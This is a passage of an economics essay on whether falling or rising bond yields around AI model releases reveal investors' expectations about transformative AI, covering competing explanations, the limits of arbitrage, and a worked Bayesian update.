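With ρ = 4% and *sW* = 1, the rate is 2%. Owners' long-run wealth would have to rise by about 10% to lower the rate to 1.9%. That seems like a lot for a single AI release, but *s* could be larger. Caballero does not estimate *s* and describes the paper's numerical examples as purely illustrative.

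The July 2026 version of the paper distinguishes the long run from the investment boom that leads to it. During the boom, interest rates rise because companies need money for equipment. Rates fall only after enough AI capital is in place. Caballero interprets the fall in long-term yields around AI releases as a response to news about this later period.

If AI causes a temporary investment boom, good news about AI should raise short-term real yields and lower distant forward rates. But Andrews and Farboodi find that TIPS yields fell most at short maturities around the 17 releases that brought general AI closer. This would fit the model only if investors expected the boom to end very soon. The model better explains the overall rise in real yields since 2023, because the investment boom is still under way.

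### Safer government debt

All the explanations so far treat US government bonds as safe. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Lustig and Paron argue that the yields on these bonds include compensation for the government's weak finances. Faster growth would improve those finances, so yields could fall even though investors had become more optimistic about growth.

Tax revenue grows slightly faster than the economy because rising incomes push people into higher tax brackets. Much government spending depends on things other than the size of the economy. The number of old people largely determines the cost of Medicare, and Congress sets many other budgets each year. The Congressional Budget Office, which makes budget forecasts for Congress, estimates that if productivity grew 0.1 percentage points more slowly each year, revenue would fall by $572 billion over a decade, but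 mandatory spending would fall by only $43 billion.

Kung and colleagues extend this reasoning over 30 years. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual growth would raise the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion, or about 4%. If markets fully priced this in, ordinary Treasury yields would fall by about 70 basis points. With an extra 0.5 percentage points of growth, debt would reach about 124% of GDP in 2055 instead of 172%.

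The ten-year yield fell by 6.6 to 9.0 basis points around the 17 AI releases in their sample, depending on the window. By their estimate, explaining this fall requires each release to raise expected growth by only about 0.01 percentage points. Thirty releases would add 0.3 to 0.4 points, which is much more believable than a fall of 1.47 points.

However, the estimate of 70 basis points is doubtful. In the CBO's forecast, the government spends more than it collects in taxes for decades, even excluding interest payments. Kung and colleagues put the present value of these deficits over the next 30 years at $12.5 trillion. To match the debt's market value of $32.1 trillion, they have to assume surpluses after 2055 with a present value of $44.6 trillion.

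Other estimates of the effect are much smaller. In Wachter and Wachter's model, AI adds several percentage points to expected growth, yet the improvement in government finances lowers yields by only 20 to 40 basis points.

Congress might also spend the extra revenue or cut taxes. Kung and colleagues point out that tax cuts in 2001 and 2003 quickly used up the surpluses of the late 1990s. PIMCO notes that the government might have to spend more on benefits if AI put many people out of work. Revenue could also rise more slowly than expected if income moved from wages to lightly taxed profits.

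The price of default insurance is a more direct test. If a lower risk of default explained the fall in yields, the annual cost of insuring US debt should also have fallen by about 10 basis points. Andrews and Farboodi found that the cost of five-year insurance mostly moved around AI releases as it did around random dates. Five years may be too short to show an improvement that takes decades, but five-year bond yields fell too.

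This evidence weakens the default explanation but doesn't refute every version of the fiscal one. A government that can create dollars is more likely to let inflation erode its debts than to default on them. When Kung and colleagues divide up the effect of 0.1 points of extra growth, they attribute 39 basis points to lower expected inflation, 44 to a lower term premium and 17 to greater demand for Treasuries as a safe and convenient asset. None of it is compensation for default. (These figures add up to about 100 basis points, not 70, because they come from a separate calculation.)

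Lower expected inflation can't explain why TIPS yields fell, because TIPS protect their owners from inflation. A lower term premium could be part of the explanation, and PIMCO estimates that it accounts for around half of the fall in long-term yields around releases. This estimate fits the fiscal explanation, but the term premium could also fall because nervous households want safe long-term assets.

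If yields fell less around the same releases in countries with little government debt, that would support the explanation based on US government finances. If they fell just as much, US government finances would probably not be the main reason.

### Borrowing to build data centers

Good news about AI also gives companies a reason to borrow and invest more, which pushes interest rates up, as Fed governor Michael Barr has argued.

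Technology companies raised $250 billion in debt between January and early June 2026, according to Morgan Stanley figures in Reuters' *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026). In May, the 30-year Treasury yield reached its highest level since 2007, and analysts partly blamed AI borrowing, along with inflation fears and changing expectations of Fed policy.

*How AI Debt Financing Impacts Duration Supply and Interest Rates* (De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls, 2026) describes how this borrowing affects the market for long-term bonds. Companies sell long-term bonds, which compete with Treasuries for investors' money. They also take out floating-rate loans from private lenders. A borrower can then use a swap contract to exchange its floating interest payments for fixed ones, which has much the same effect on the market as selling more long-term bonds.

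Large technology companies' bonds may be competing less with Treasuries. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) argues that company bonds raise Treasury yields most when investors see the two as close substitutes. Since late 2025, the extra yield on many large technology companies' bonds has risen towards normal levels for corporate debt, making these bonds less like Treasuries.

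Yields fell around AI releases, but they should have risen if the main effect of a release were to increase investment demand. However, companies usually reveal their spending plans in earnings reports and bond sales, not when a new model comes out, so borrowing to fund AI investment could have raised yields on other days. That would fit the overall rise in yields. An event study of spending announcements would be a fairer test of whether investment demand raises yields.

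Investment can even fall after good news. A company that expects much better equipment next year may delay buying equipment it can't resell. Andrews and Farboodi cite a model by Chetty (2007) in which such delays lower interest rates. However, technology companies' investment has risen steeply since 2024, which suggests that they are not waiting.

### Comparing the predictions

The table shows how prices would react to good news about AI progress under each explanation. The papers do not cover every price, so some entries are inferences from the explanation. The corporate spread is the extra yield on company bonds over government bonds.

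| Explanation | Real yields | Cost of US default insurance | Corporate spread | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower expected growth | Fall | Little change or rise | Widens | Unclear |
| Lower chance of extreme outcomes | Fall | Little change | Little change | Rise |
| Gains bypass bondholders | Fall slightly | Unclear | Probably widens | Unclear |
| Race for wealth | Rise | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
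| Owners save more | Rise during the boom, fall later | Unclear | Unclear | Rise |
| Safer government debt | Fall | Falls or little change | Widens | Unclear |
| Investment demand | Rise | Unclear | May widen | Rise |
| Observed around the 17 releases that brought general AI closer | Fell | Little lasting change | Narrowed slightly, not significantly | Little lasting change |

The fall in real yields is evidence against investment demand or the race for wealth being the main response to releases. The spread between company and government bond yields is weak evidence against the explanations based on slower growth or safer government debt. If investors had become gloomier about growth, the spread should have widened because they would have worried more about companies repaying their debts. It should also have widened if only government debt had become safer, because government yields would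 have fallen more than company yields.

Neither result is decisive, because AI also affects companies directly. A release that made Treasuries safer might have made technology companies safer too, leaving the spread unchanged. Share prices are also so volatile that even a fairly large reaction could go unnoticed.

Several of these effects probably operate together. For example, a release might add 5 basis points to yields through higher growth expectations and subtract 15 through greater demand for safe assets. Yields would then fall by 10 basis points even though investors expected faster growth. The observed fall in yields therefore does not show whether investors raised or lowered their growth forecasts.

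### Why yields did not rise after disappointing releases

None of these explanations predicts that yields fall after good news but stay roughly the same after bad news. If a sign of faster AI progress makes people want more safe bonds, for example, a disappointing model should make them want fewer. Yet yields did not rise around the 13 releases that pushed the general AI forecast later.

As Andrews and Farboodi suggest, these releases may really have been mildly good news. A model might do little to bring general AI as Metaculus defines it closer, and still convince investors that AI will eventually be very powerful. Andrews and Farboodi also sorted releases by the forecast's 25th and 75th percentiles instead of its median, but the results were similar.

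Errors in sorting releases into good and bad news could produce the same pattern. Suppose good releases lower yields by 15 basis points and bad ones raise them by 15. If the 17 releases classed as good include 4 bad ones, yields fall by an average of 8 basis points in that group. If the 13 classed as bad include 6 good ones, yields rise by an average of only 1 basis point, which is far too little to detect. Yields would appear to react differently to good and bad news even though the true reactions were equally strong.

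In this example, 19 of the 30 releases are good news. If the surprises are all the same size, investors who forecast accurately should not be pleasantly surprised that often, but it could happen by luck over three years.

Other prices suggest that the 13 releases may have been bad news for the economy. Corporate spreads widened significantly around them, and the gap between ordinary and TIPS yields narrowed, most of all at short maturities. Investors who feared a weaker economy would want more compensation for lending to companies and would expect less inflation. They would also buy government bonds, which would lower yields and could cancel out a rise caused by slower AI progress. But the S&P 500 did not fall for long around these releases, and it probably would have if investors had become much more worried.

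Yields might also fall after any release because it removes uncertainty. If investors dislike holding long-term bonds when important news is due, they demand a slightly higher yield beforehand and accept a lower one afterwards, whatever the news is. This would explain why yields fell repeatedly even if the releases didn't keep surprising investors. Andrews and Farboodi cite Savor and Wilson (2013), who found that Treasury bonds earned extra returns of about 3 basis points on days with scheduled economic announcements. But when the yield on a ten-year bond falls by 10 basis points, its owner gains about 1%, or more than 30 times as much. AI releases seem unlikely to matter so much more to bond investors than inflation and jobs reports.

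The difference between the two groups may also be partly due to chance. When Andrews and Farboodi split the sample by period, yields fell around disappointing releases in some periods and rose in others. With only 13 disappointing releases, they could easily have missed a moderate rise in yields.

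## Deciding how much weight market prices deserve

Even if economists agreed on how AI affects interest rates, bond yields would be useful evidence about AI only if bond investors knew something about it. The main reason to think they do is that ignorance could cost them a lot of money.

In January 2023, Chow and colleagues estimated how much private investors would lose if yields on US government bonds rose. These investors held about $17 trillion of the bonds, whose prices would fall by about 4% on average for each percentage-point rise in yields. A three-point rise would therefore cost them roughly $2 trillion. Slightly more than half of the exposure came from bonds with over ten years left, so a three-point rise in long-term yields alone would cost about $1 trillion. Chow and colleagues thought skilled traders were unlikely to overlook a mistake of that size.

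Anyone who thinks long-term bonds are mispriced in this way can bet against them. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has written that he did this with 30-year government bonds. They can also borrow for a long time at a fixed rate and spend the money now. Someone who thinks humanity has a 50% chance of dying out within a year, and who borrows $10 at zero interest, expects to repay only $5 on average. They benefit from borrowing even if bond prices never correct, but few people can borrow as cheaply as the US government. For most households, the closest option is a long fixed-rate mortgage.

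### The trade in numbers

To bet against a bond by selling it short, a trader borrows it, sells it, and later buys it back to return to the lender. In the example below, a trader sells short $1 million of an inflation-protected zero-coupon bond with 20 years left and a real yield of 3%, about the level of November 2026. After subtracting inflation and the fee for borrowing the bond, the cash from the sale earns 1.5% a year.

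| What happens to the bond's yield | Trader's gain or loss, after inflation |
|---|---|
| Rises to 5% immediately | +$319,000 |
| Stays at 3% for ten years | −$183,000 |
| Stays at 3% for ten years, then rises to 5% | +$52,000 |
| Falls to 1% immediately | −$480,000 |

Waiting costs the trader about 1.5% a year, because the bond gains 3% while the cash earns only 1.5%. The possible gain also shrinks, because after ten years the bond has only ten years left and its price reacts less to yields. The trader can avoid this shrinkage, but not the annual loss, by switching to a new 20-year bond every year. The trade then breaks even only if the chance of a two-point jump in yields is almost 5% each year, or almost 40% over ten years. Someone who gives transformative AI a 20% chance within ten years could reasonably turn this trade down.

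The bet has paid off since Chow and colleagues suggested it. A 20-year bond of this kind lost about 17% of its value after inflation between January 2023 and November 2026. But AI shares were a far better investment, so investors who were optimistic about AI had little reason to make the bond bet. In the Future of Life Institute's *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)*, a September 2025 interview, Halperin put Nvidia's gain since the original post at about 1,000%.

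### Why informed traders may not correct the price

A trader can be right about AI and still go broke. A trader who bets on rising yields with $300,000 to cover losses has to close the position if yields first fall to 1%, even if they later rise to 5%. Shleifer and Vishny (1997) argue in *The Limits of Arbitrage* that professionals are especially vulnerable because they mostly trade with other people's money. Clients who see losses may not know whether the trader was wrong or too early. If they withdraw their money, the trader has to give up the bet just when the price is furthest from its correct level.

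Halperin accepts that such problems are worse for bets that take a long time to pay off. He gives the example of presidential betting markets, which can greatly overrate hopeless candidates four years before an election. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if such a candidate wins costs 5 cents. Someone who bets against the candidate puts up 95 cents to win 5, a return of only 1.3% a year even if the candidate is certain to lose. Unless the exchange pays interest on the stake, a government bond is a better investment, so nobody corrects the odds.

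Bond traders don't have to wait that long, because they profit as soon as other investors change their minds. But they may still have to wait many years if other investors ignore AI until its economic effects are obvious.

*No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI*, a reply to Chow and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a more basic objection. It uses the example of a machine that produces $100 the day after transformative AI arrives. If everyone is then dead or so rich that money hardly matters, the $100 is worthless to the machine's owner. Nobody should buy the machine shortly before that day, so nobody should buy it earlier in the hope of reselling it. Similarly, a bet on higher interest rates pays off only if other people change their behavior while money is still useful. The post estimates that tens of millions of people would have to save less before interest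 rates moved. It concludes that interest rates reflect the views of upper-middle-class consumers more than those of the best-informed investors.

This objection is strongest if AI suddenly kills everyone. In a boom, money loses its value more gradually. With θ = 1, a dollar after one year of 30% growth is worth 78% of what it would have been worth with 2% growth, and after five years it is worth 30%. A trader who profits early in the boom therefore has time to enjoy the money. Chow and colleagues had already answered that winnings are useless only if AI takes over very quickly and traders do not anticipate it.

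Winnings might even become more valuable. In Maresca's 2025 model, households that are richer when AI arrives control more of AI's labor afterwards. One commenter on the forum post knew many investors who expected transformative AI soon and were betting on it, partly because they thought property might still matter. But they bought AI shares, which offered better returns than bets on interest rates, and some took out cheap 30-year mortgages. The post's author agreed that such bets make sense, and said the post had adopted Chow and colleagues' narrow definition of transformative AI only for the sake of argument.

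Informed investors bet on AI mostly outside the bond market. The commenter called interest rates a "bad and lagging indicator" compared with AI shares, but also thought most bond investors did not expect transformative AI soon.

### Whether bond investors have studied the question

A price can't reflect information that no trader has considered. Huberman and Regev (2001) describe a well-known example in *Contagious Speculation and a Cure for Cancer*. Shares of EntreMed, a small biotechnology company, rose from about $12 on a Friday in May 1998 to about $52 the following Monday, after a front-page story in the Sunday *New York Times* about a possible cancer treatment. The journal *Nature* and several newspapers, including the *Times*, had reported the discovery more than five months earlier. The shares stayed above $30 for the next three weeks.

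The EntreMed case shows that published information can have little effect on a price until it attracts attention. But few analysts follow a company that small, while thousands of professionals study US government bonds. The case also doesn't show that investors had been wrong to ignore the news, because the treatment never became the hoped-for cure.

Covid is a better test, because it affected the whole economy. Chinese authorities locked down Wuhan on 23 January 2020, yet the S&P 500 rose to a record on 19 February. It then fell 34% in less than five weeks. Bond investors seem to have worried sooner, as the ten-year Treasury yield fell from 1.88% on 2 January to 1.51% at the end of the month. Stock investors' slow reaction may have been partly rational, since earlier outbreaks such as SARS had faded before doing much economic damage.

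For markets to be badly wrong about AI, investors would have to overlook it for years, whereas they overlooked Covid for only weeks. A longer delay is possible because Covid had many precedents and produced alarming new figures every day, while economic growth of 30% a year has no precedent. In the computer boom, bond yields peaked about four years after productivity accelerated.

Ordinary savers also have little reason to study the question. Suppose someone has $2 million to spend over 40 years, earns no interest, and has θ = 1. They would normally spend $50,000 a year. If they learn that humanity has a 20% chance of dying out in ten years, their best plan is to spend about $59,000 a year until then and $47,000 a year afterwards. Switching to this plan benefits them only as much as a permanent 0.5% increase in spending. Even with a 50% chance of extinction, the equivalent increase is just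 5.6%. Many people would not rearrange their finances for gains this small, even if they believed the forecast.

In *Basil Halperin*, an interview on the Justified Posteriors podcast, Halperin said that market prices reflect the beliefs of the marginal trader, not the average person. The marginal trader is undecided between buying and selling, and probably has better information or stronger incentives than most people. But Halperin also described asset prices as roughly an average of investors' beliefs, weighted by their wealth and perhaps their risk tolerance. By that description, a small group of experts would barely affect yields unless it controlled a lot of money. Leopold Aschenbrenner expects interest rates to rise once bond traders take AI into account, but the AI-focused hedge fund he founded, Situational Awareness, managed only about $1.5 billion by September 2025, equal to about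 0.005% of tradable US government debt.

Inattention was a better explanation for low yields in January 2023 than it is now. Halperin told the Future of Life Institute that very few people in finance had been thinking about these ideas two or three years earlier, but that investment banks had since begun to study AI's effect on long-run growth. By 2026 the bond manager PIMCO had published an analysis of AI and interest rates. Andrews and Farboodi's finding that yields move around the time of AI releases also suggests that some bond investors are paying attention. These investors may still disagree with Chow and colleagues about how AI affects interest rates, in which case low yields would be weak evidence of how soon they expect transformative AI.

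### What AI companies know that investors do not

Even attentive investors do not see everything, because AI companies can test new models and research methods in private and may never publish what they find.

Secret information sometimes reaches prices anyway. Chow and colleagues cite the example of Armen Alchian, an economist at RAND when the United States was testing hydrogen bombs in 1954. He noticed that shares in lithium producers had soared, while shares in producers of other metals the bombs might have contained had not, and correctly guessed that the bombs used lithium. His superiors suppressed the paper he wrote about it. Halperin also cites a study by Suresh Naidu and co-authors, which looked at secret US-backed coups during the Cold War and found that shares in companies that stood to benefit rose before the coups.

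Those secrets affected particular companies, which made them easy to trade on. An AI researcher who learned of a breakthrough and wanted to profit from it would probably buy shares in a chipmaker rather than sell government bonds. Leaks should therefore affect share prices sooner than bond yields.

Halperin concedes that a few people working in a basement could develop powerful AI without affecting prices. He considers this unlikely, since companies now need huge data centers that everyone can see. But a company that used AI to automate its own research could make a lot of progress without building anything visible. Investors might then know how much computing power it had but not how well it was using it.

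### Comparing market prices with other forecasts

Nobody has a direct market forecast to compare with bond yields. In the Justified Posteriors interview, Halperin complained that he had repeatedly searched for a real-money market on very fast economic growth or the long-term arrival of advanced AI and found none. The best he knew of was a contract on the betting exchange Kalshi about whether an AI would pass a demanding conversation test by 2030. An AI could pass that test without much effect on economic growth.

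Other forecasts come from people with very different incentives:

| Forecaster | Forecast | Main reward |
|---|---|---|
| Bond investors | 14% chance of transformative AI within ten years and 41% within thirty, if AI caused the whole rise in yields since January 2023 | Trading profits, often judged every year |
| Investment banks and consultancies | Average ten-year growth forecasts little changed by September 2025 | Clients and reputation |
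| Daron Acemoglu, academic economist | AI adds about 0.7% to productivity in total over ten years | Academic reputation |
| Basil Halperin, academic economist | 10–15% chance of dramatic change before 2030, and 50–80% between 2035 and 2050 | Academic reputation |
| Metaculus users | More than 95% chance of human-level AI before 2040 | Points for accuracy |

Halperin told the Future of Life Institute that he was substantially more optimistic about transformative AI than markets were. If his chances of transformative AI add up to at least 60% by 2050, they would add about three percentage points to the 30-year real yield, which was 2.6% when he gave them. He also saves only as much for retirement as he needs to receive his employer's full contribution. So he gives more weight to other evidence, such as how quickly AI systems are becoming able to do longer tasks, even though he was among the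 first to argue for using interest rates to forecast AI.

He recommends using interest rates as a sanity check, mainly on forecasts that transformative AI will arrive within a few years. In his March 2026 Mercatus Center interview, he pointed out that AI investors and bond investors could both be right. AI companies could keep growing very fast and set off a boom like that of the late 1990s without economic growth approaching 30%.

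The Metaculus forecast is harder to reconcile with bond prices. If human-level AI quickly made a bond worthless, a 95% chance of such AI before 2040 would add more than 20 percentage points to the yields of bonds maturing that year. Metaculus users may think growth will speed up only long after AI reaches human level, or that growth will never reach 30%. Few of them have answered the site's separate question about 30% growth.

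Metaculus users get points for accurate forecasts, which rewards honesty but gives them less reason to do extensive research than a large trading profit would. They also wait decades for their score on a question about the 2040s. Bond traders have more money at stake, but they can profit from predicting next month's inflation report without any view on the 2040s. Both groups therefore spend little of their effort forecasting growth that far ahead.

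In 2023, Chow and colleagues started from various AI forecasts and calculated the yields they implied. Their model assumed that transformative AI had a 15% chance of causing extinction and would otherwise raise growth to 30% a year.

| Chance of transformative AI | Added to the 30-year real yield (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 |
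| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 |

The 45% forecast came from Ajeya Cotra. With the chance of transformative AI set to zero, the model gave a yield of 2.8%, well above the actual 1.6%. Its estimates of the change in yields are therefore more useful than those of their level. They support Halperin's narrow use of interest rates, because forecasts of AI within a few years imply an obvious change in yields, while a 10% or 20% chance by 2043 implies a change that could easily have other causes.

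Halperin would not say what probability he would infer from a given yield, but he told Justified Posteriors that he would be "pretty surprised and interested" if real interest rates rose by another percentage point. The ten-year real yield has since risen by almost that much, from 1.8% to 2.78% by 23 November 2026, while the 30-year yield has risen by only 0.6 points. A larger rise at ten years than at thirty could mean that investors expect transformative AI soon, but tighter Federal Reserve policy would produce the same pattern.

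### A worked example of changing one's mind

The following numbers are an illustration, not estimates. Suppose a reader has studied the technology and thinks transformative AI has a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years. The reader then learns that the 30-year real yield is low, which here means below 4%. If transformative AI is not coming, a low yield has a probability of 0.95. The reader also has to decide how likely a low yield would be if transformative AI were coming. If the answer is 0.6, Bayes' rule gives

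0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 39%

If the answer is 0.1, the reader's belief falls to about 10%. The next table shows the results for other starting beliefs.

| Belief before seeing the yield | Belief afterwards, if the answer is 0.6 | Belief afterwards, if the answer is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14% | 3% |
| 50% | 39% | 10% |
| 90% | 85% | 49% |

The choice between 0.6 and 0.1 depends on how likely three steps are. For yields to be high, investors would have to see transformative AI coming, enough of them would have to act on that belief in the bond market, and their trades would have to push yields up a lot. If each step has a 75% chance, given the ones before it, the probability of high yields is 0.42 and the probability of low yields is 0.58. For the probability of low yields to be 0.1, each step would need a chance of about 97%.

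That is too much confidence. Informed investors seem to prefer buying AI shares to betting against bonds, which casts doubt on the second step. The third step fails in the model featured on Marginal Revolution, in which bondholders miss out on the boom.

The right answer also depends on when AI would transform the economy. If explosive growth were only a few years away, investors would probably have seen many signs of it, and even a moderate belief in it would raise yields a lot. An answer of 0.3 might then be reasonable, and it would lower a belief of 50% to 24%. If the transformation were to come in the 2040s, investors today might give it only a modest chance, which would add less than a percentage point to the 30-year yield. The answer could then be 0.9, which would lower a belief of 50% only to 49%.

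Readers should also check whether their estimate already reflects this evidence. Someone who settled on 50% partly because economists and investors seemed unconvinced by AI has already made some of the adjustment, so applying the full formula would count those doubts twice.
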